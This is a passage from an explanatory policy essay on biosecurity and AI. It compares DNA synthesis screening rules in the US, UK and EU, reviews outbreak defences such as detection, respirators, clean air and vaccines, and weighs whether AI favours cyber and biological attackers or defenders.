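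Surveillance differs from the other four harms because the government both writes the rules and does the watching. A bank doesn't decide whether it must reimburse fraud victims, but intelligence agencies advise the lawmakers who set their limits and often know facts that the public doesn't. Encryption depends less on an agency's good faith than a warrant rule does, but it still depends on the government allowing people to use it.

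### Screening DNA orders

Someone who gets perfect advice from an AI model still needs physical materials. Scientists often order synthetic DNA from companies that make it to specification, and screening checks those orders. Software compares each order with known sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Staff also verify who the customer is and, in doubtful cases, ask what the order is for. Even with an expert adviser, an amateur usually cannot answer these questions as a legitimate vaccine researcher can.

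The legal position differs considerably between the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

| | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| US | National policy issued on November 5, fully in force from October 2027 | Researchers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers who want to sell to them |
| UK | Voluntary guidance since October 2024; ministers considering a law | Nobody |
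| EU | Proposed regulation, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, if adopted |

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the American policy is stricter than the one it replaced. Suppliers could previously vouch for their own screening software, but now they must use software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in a laboratory, must refuse jobs that verified software has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

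The policy applies only where federal money is involved. Private companies and individuals are free to ignore it, and a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, Wang (2026) writes that the bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but noted that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older benchtop machines but does not require it. A future administration could also withdraw the policy.

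Two bills would extend screening to private customers. The Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make all gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Republican Tom Cotton introduced it in January, with Democrat Amy Klobuchar as co-sponsor. The House bill, H.R. 10197, has been with a committee since August 31, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). Neither has passed, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and pass one law early in the next Congress.

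Support for a law requiring screening is unusually broad. Major American suppliers want one, partly because companies that screen now compete with others that save money by not screening. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that researchers, security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in an open letter in June.

British guidance asks suppliers to verify a customer's identity for every order and to have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Companies that ignore the guidance face no penalty. In August 2026, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported that ministers were considering amending existing laws to make screening compulsory.

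The EU's proposal has the widest coverage and the heaviest penalties. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports fines of up to 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Health ministers held only a first debate on the regulation in June, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. Member states would enforce it, so the quality of enforcement may vary.

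Coverage elsewhere is even patchier. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* notes that no binding worldwide standard exists. China has no national guidance, although some of its largest suppliers have promised to screen. Mehta and Hopkins think an American law could partly make up for this, because American buyers account for 30–40% of purchases worldwide and foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep selling to them. They estimate that it could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. That depends on foreign suppliers screening all their customers, but they could screen only the American ones.

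The cost of screening appears modest. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent, and points to free screening software. The benefit figure depends on a guess about how likely an attack is, which nobody can measure well. But screening costs so little compared with a pandemic that even a small reduction in risk would justify it.

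In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported that they had found gaps in screening software and worked with its makers to fix them. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* proposes using AI to judge what an ordered sequence does, so that screening no longer depends only on lists of known threats.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set a target for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want companies and governments to withhold information that would help a malicious buyer work out which suppliers are lax. This secrecy may be sensible while coverage is incomplete, but it fails Kerckhoffs's principle because it relies on the attacker's ignorance. Screening fully meets the principle only when practically every supplier does it.

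### Limiting an outbreak

Other biological defences work after a pathogen has started to spread. They don't depend on its source, so they would help equally against a skilled attacker, a lucky novice, a laboratory accident or a natural disease. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, treat prevention as one part of a strategy that also includes detection, attribution, response and resilience.

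Early detection matters because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, finding an outbreak 12 days sooner means health officials start with one-sixteenth as many cases. In 2022 British officials found poliovirus in London's sewage, offered vaccine to every child in the city aged one to nine, and recorded no cases of paralysis. They already knew what to look for, but to find an unfamiliar pathogen, laboratories have to read all the genetic material in a sample and spot sequences that are new or becoming more common. This costs more and requires a lot of sampling. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the US system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats.

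Protective equipment can keep essential workers healthy while everyone else waits for a vaccine. A well-fitted N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of the particles that are hardest to catch, and reusable rubber respirators can last for months of use and be stored for years. Protecting a whole population is harder because people have to wear the equipment. Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, ran a trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages. Promotion raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42%, and villages that received surgical masks had about 11% fewer confirmed symptomatic infections. The gain was modest, but the masks were cheap and most people still did not wear them.

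Cleaner indoor air protects people without requiring them to do anything. Buildings can bring in more outdoor air, filter what they recirculate, or kill airborne microbes with ultraviolet light. During a measles epidemic near Philadelphia in 1941, about 13% of susceptible children caught the disease in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps, compared with 54% in classrooms without them. Later trials in other schools found much less benefit, perhaps because the children also mixed outside class. In 2022 Eadie and colleagues found that far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet that appears to be safer for skin and eyes, cut airborne bacteria by 98% in a room-sized chamber. The air in a chamber is much easier to clean than the air in a crowded bar, and few building owners will pay for equipment that mostly protects other people.

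Imperfect measures can together stop an epidemic. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. If masks and cleaner air each prevent 40% of infections, that number falls to 3 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 1.1, and the outbreak still grows slowly. Another measure that prevents 20% lowers it to about 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. These numbers are invented, and the combined effect would probably be smaller in practice because real measures overlap.

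Vaccines have the best record. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14 to 20 million deaths in that year. But a vaccine usually has to match a particular pathogen, so one for a new pathogen arrives late. Making enough for the whole world takes even longer, and many people will refuse to be vaccinated.

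Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, considers DNA screening necessary but only one measure among many. Wang reports that Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness. Unlike most security spending, this would be useful even if no attack came, because it would also help against ordinary influenza.

### Whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) examines whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, a question on which researchers still disagree. Tests of attack alone cannot answer it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that both novices and technically trained people struggled with difficult hacking exercises when given eight hours and chatbots from August 2025. People with no security expertise can now solve the same exercises using an AI agent.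 RAND adds that these exercises do not measure how much AI helps defenders. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* also describes how much each side will benefit as unknown.

In software, defenders have some lasting advantages. They can search a program for flaws before releasing it, when no attacker has seen it. They can read the source code, which an attacker often cannot. Once they write a fix, they can copy it to millions of machines in a day at almost no cost, removing the flaw from all of them.

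A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and with a capable model they can exploit it before many owners install the update. So AI may favour defenders at a browser company while favouring attackers who target a dentist's office, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts.

A vaccine can't be sent out like a software patch. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but no Western regulator authorised a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine until December. Testing and manufacturing took most of the rest of the year. Better AI can speed up design, and perhaps help to choose candidates that are less likely to fail, but volunteers still have to receive the doses and doctors still have to wait to see who falls ill. Billions of people then have to be vaccinated one at a time.

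The need for physical work slows attackers too, as the trial of 153 novices showed, and at present it probably protects people more than any vaccine plan does. If AI or automated laboratories make that work easier for attackers, defenders will not automatically gain as much, because they have to reach almost everyone while an attacker has to succeed only once. The measures most likely to keep up with attackers are those in place before an outbreak starts, such as clean air, stored respirators and routine monitoring.

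Fraud lies somewhere in between. A bank can update its checks as quickly as a software company can, and AI may help it spot money mules' accounts. But it cannot change its customers' behaviour in the same way, and some of them will believe the fraudster over the bank.

Encryption helps people keep their conversations private from a government that is watching them, and it worked before language models existed. AI gives these people very little, because the ability to read a million conversations is of no use to someone who only wants to keep one private.
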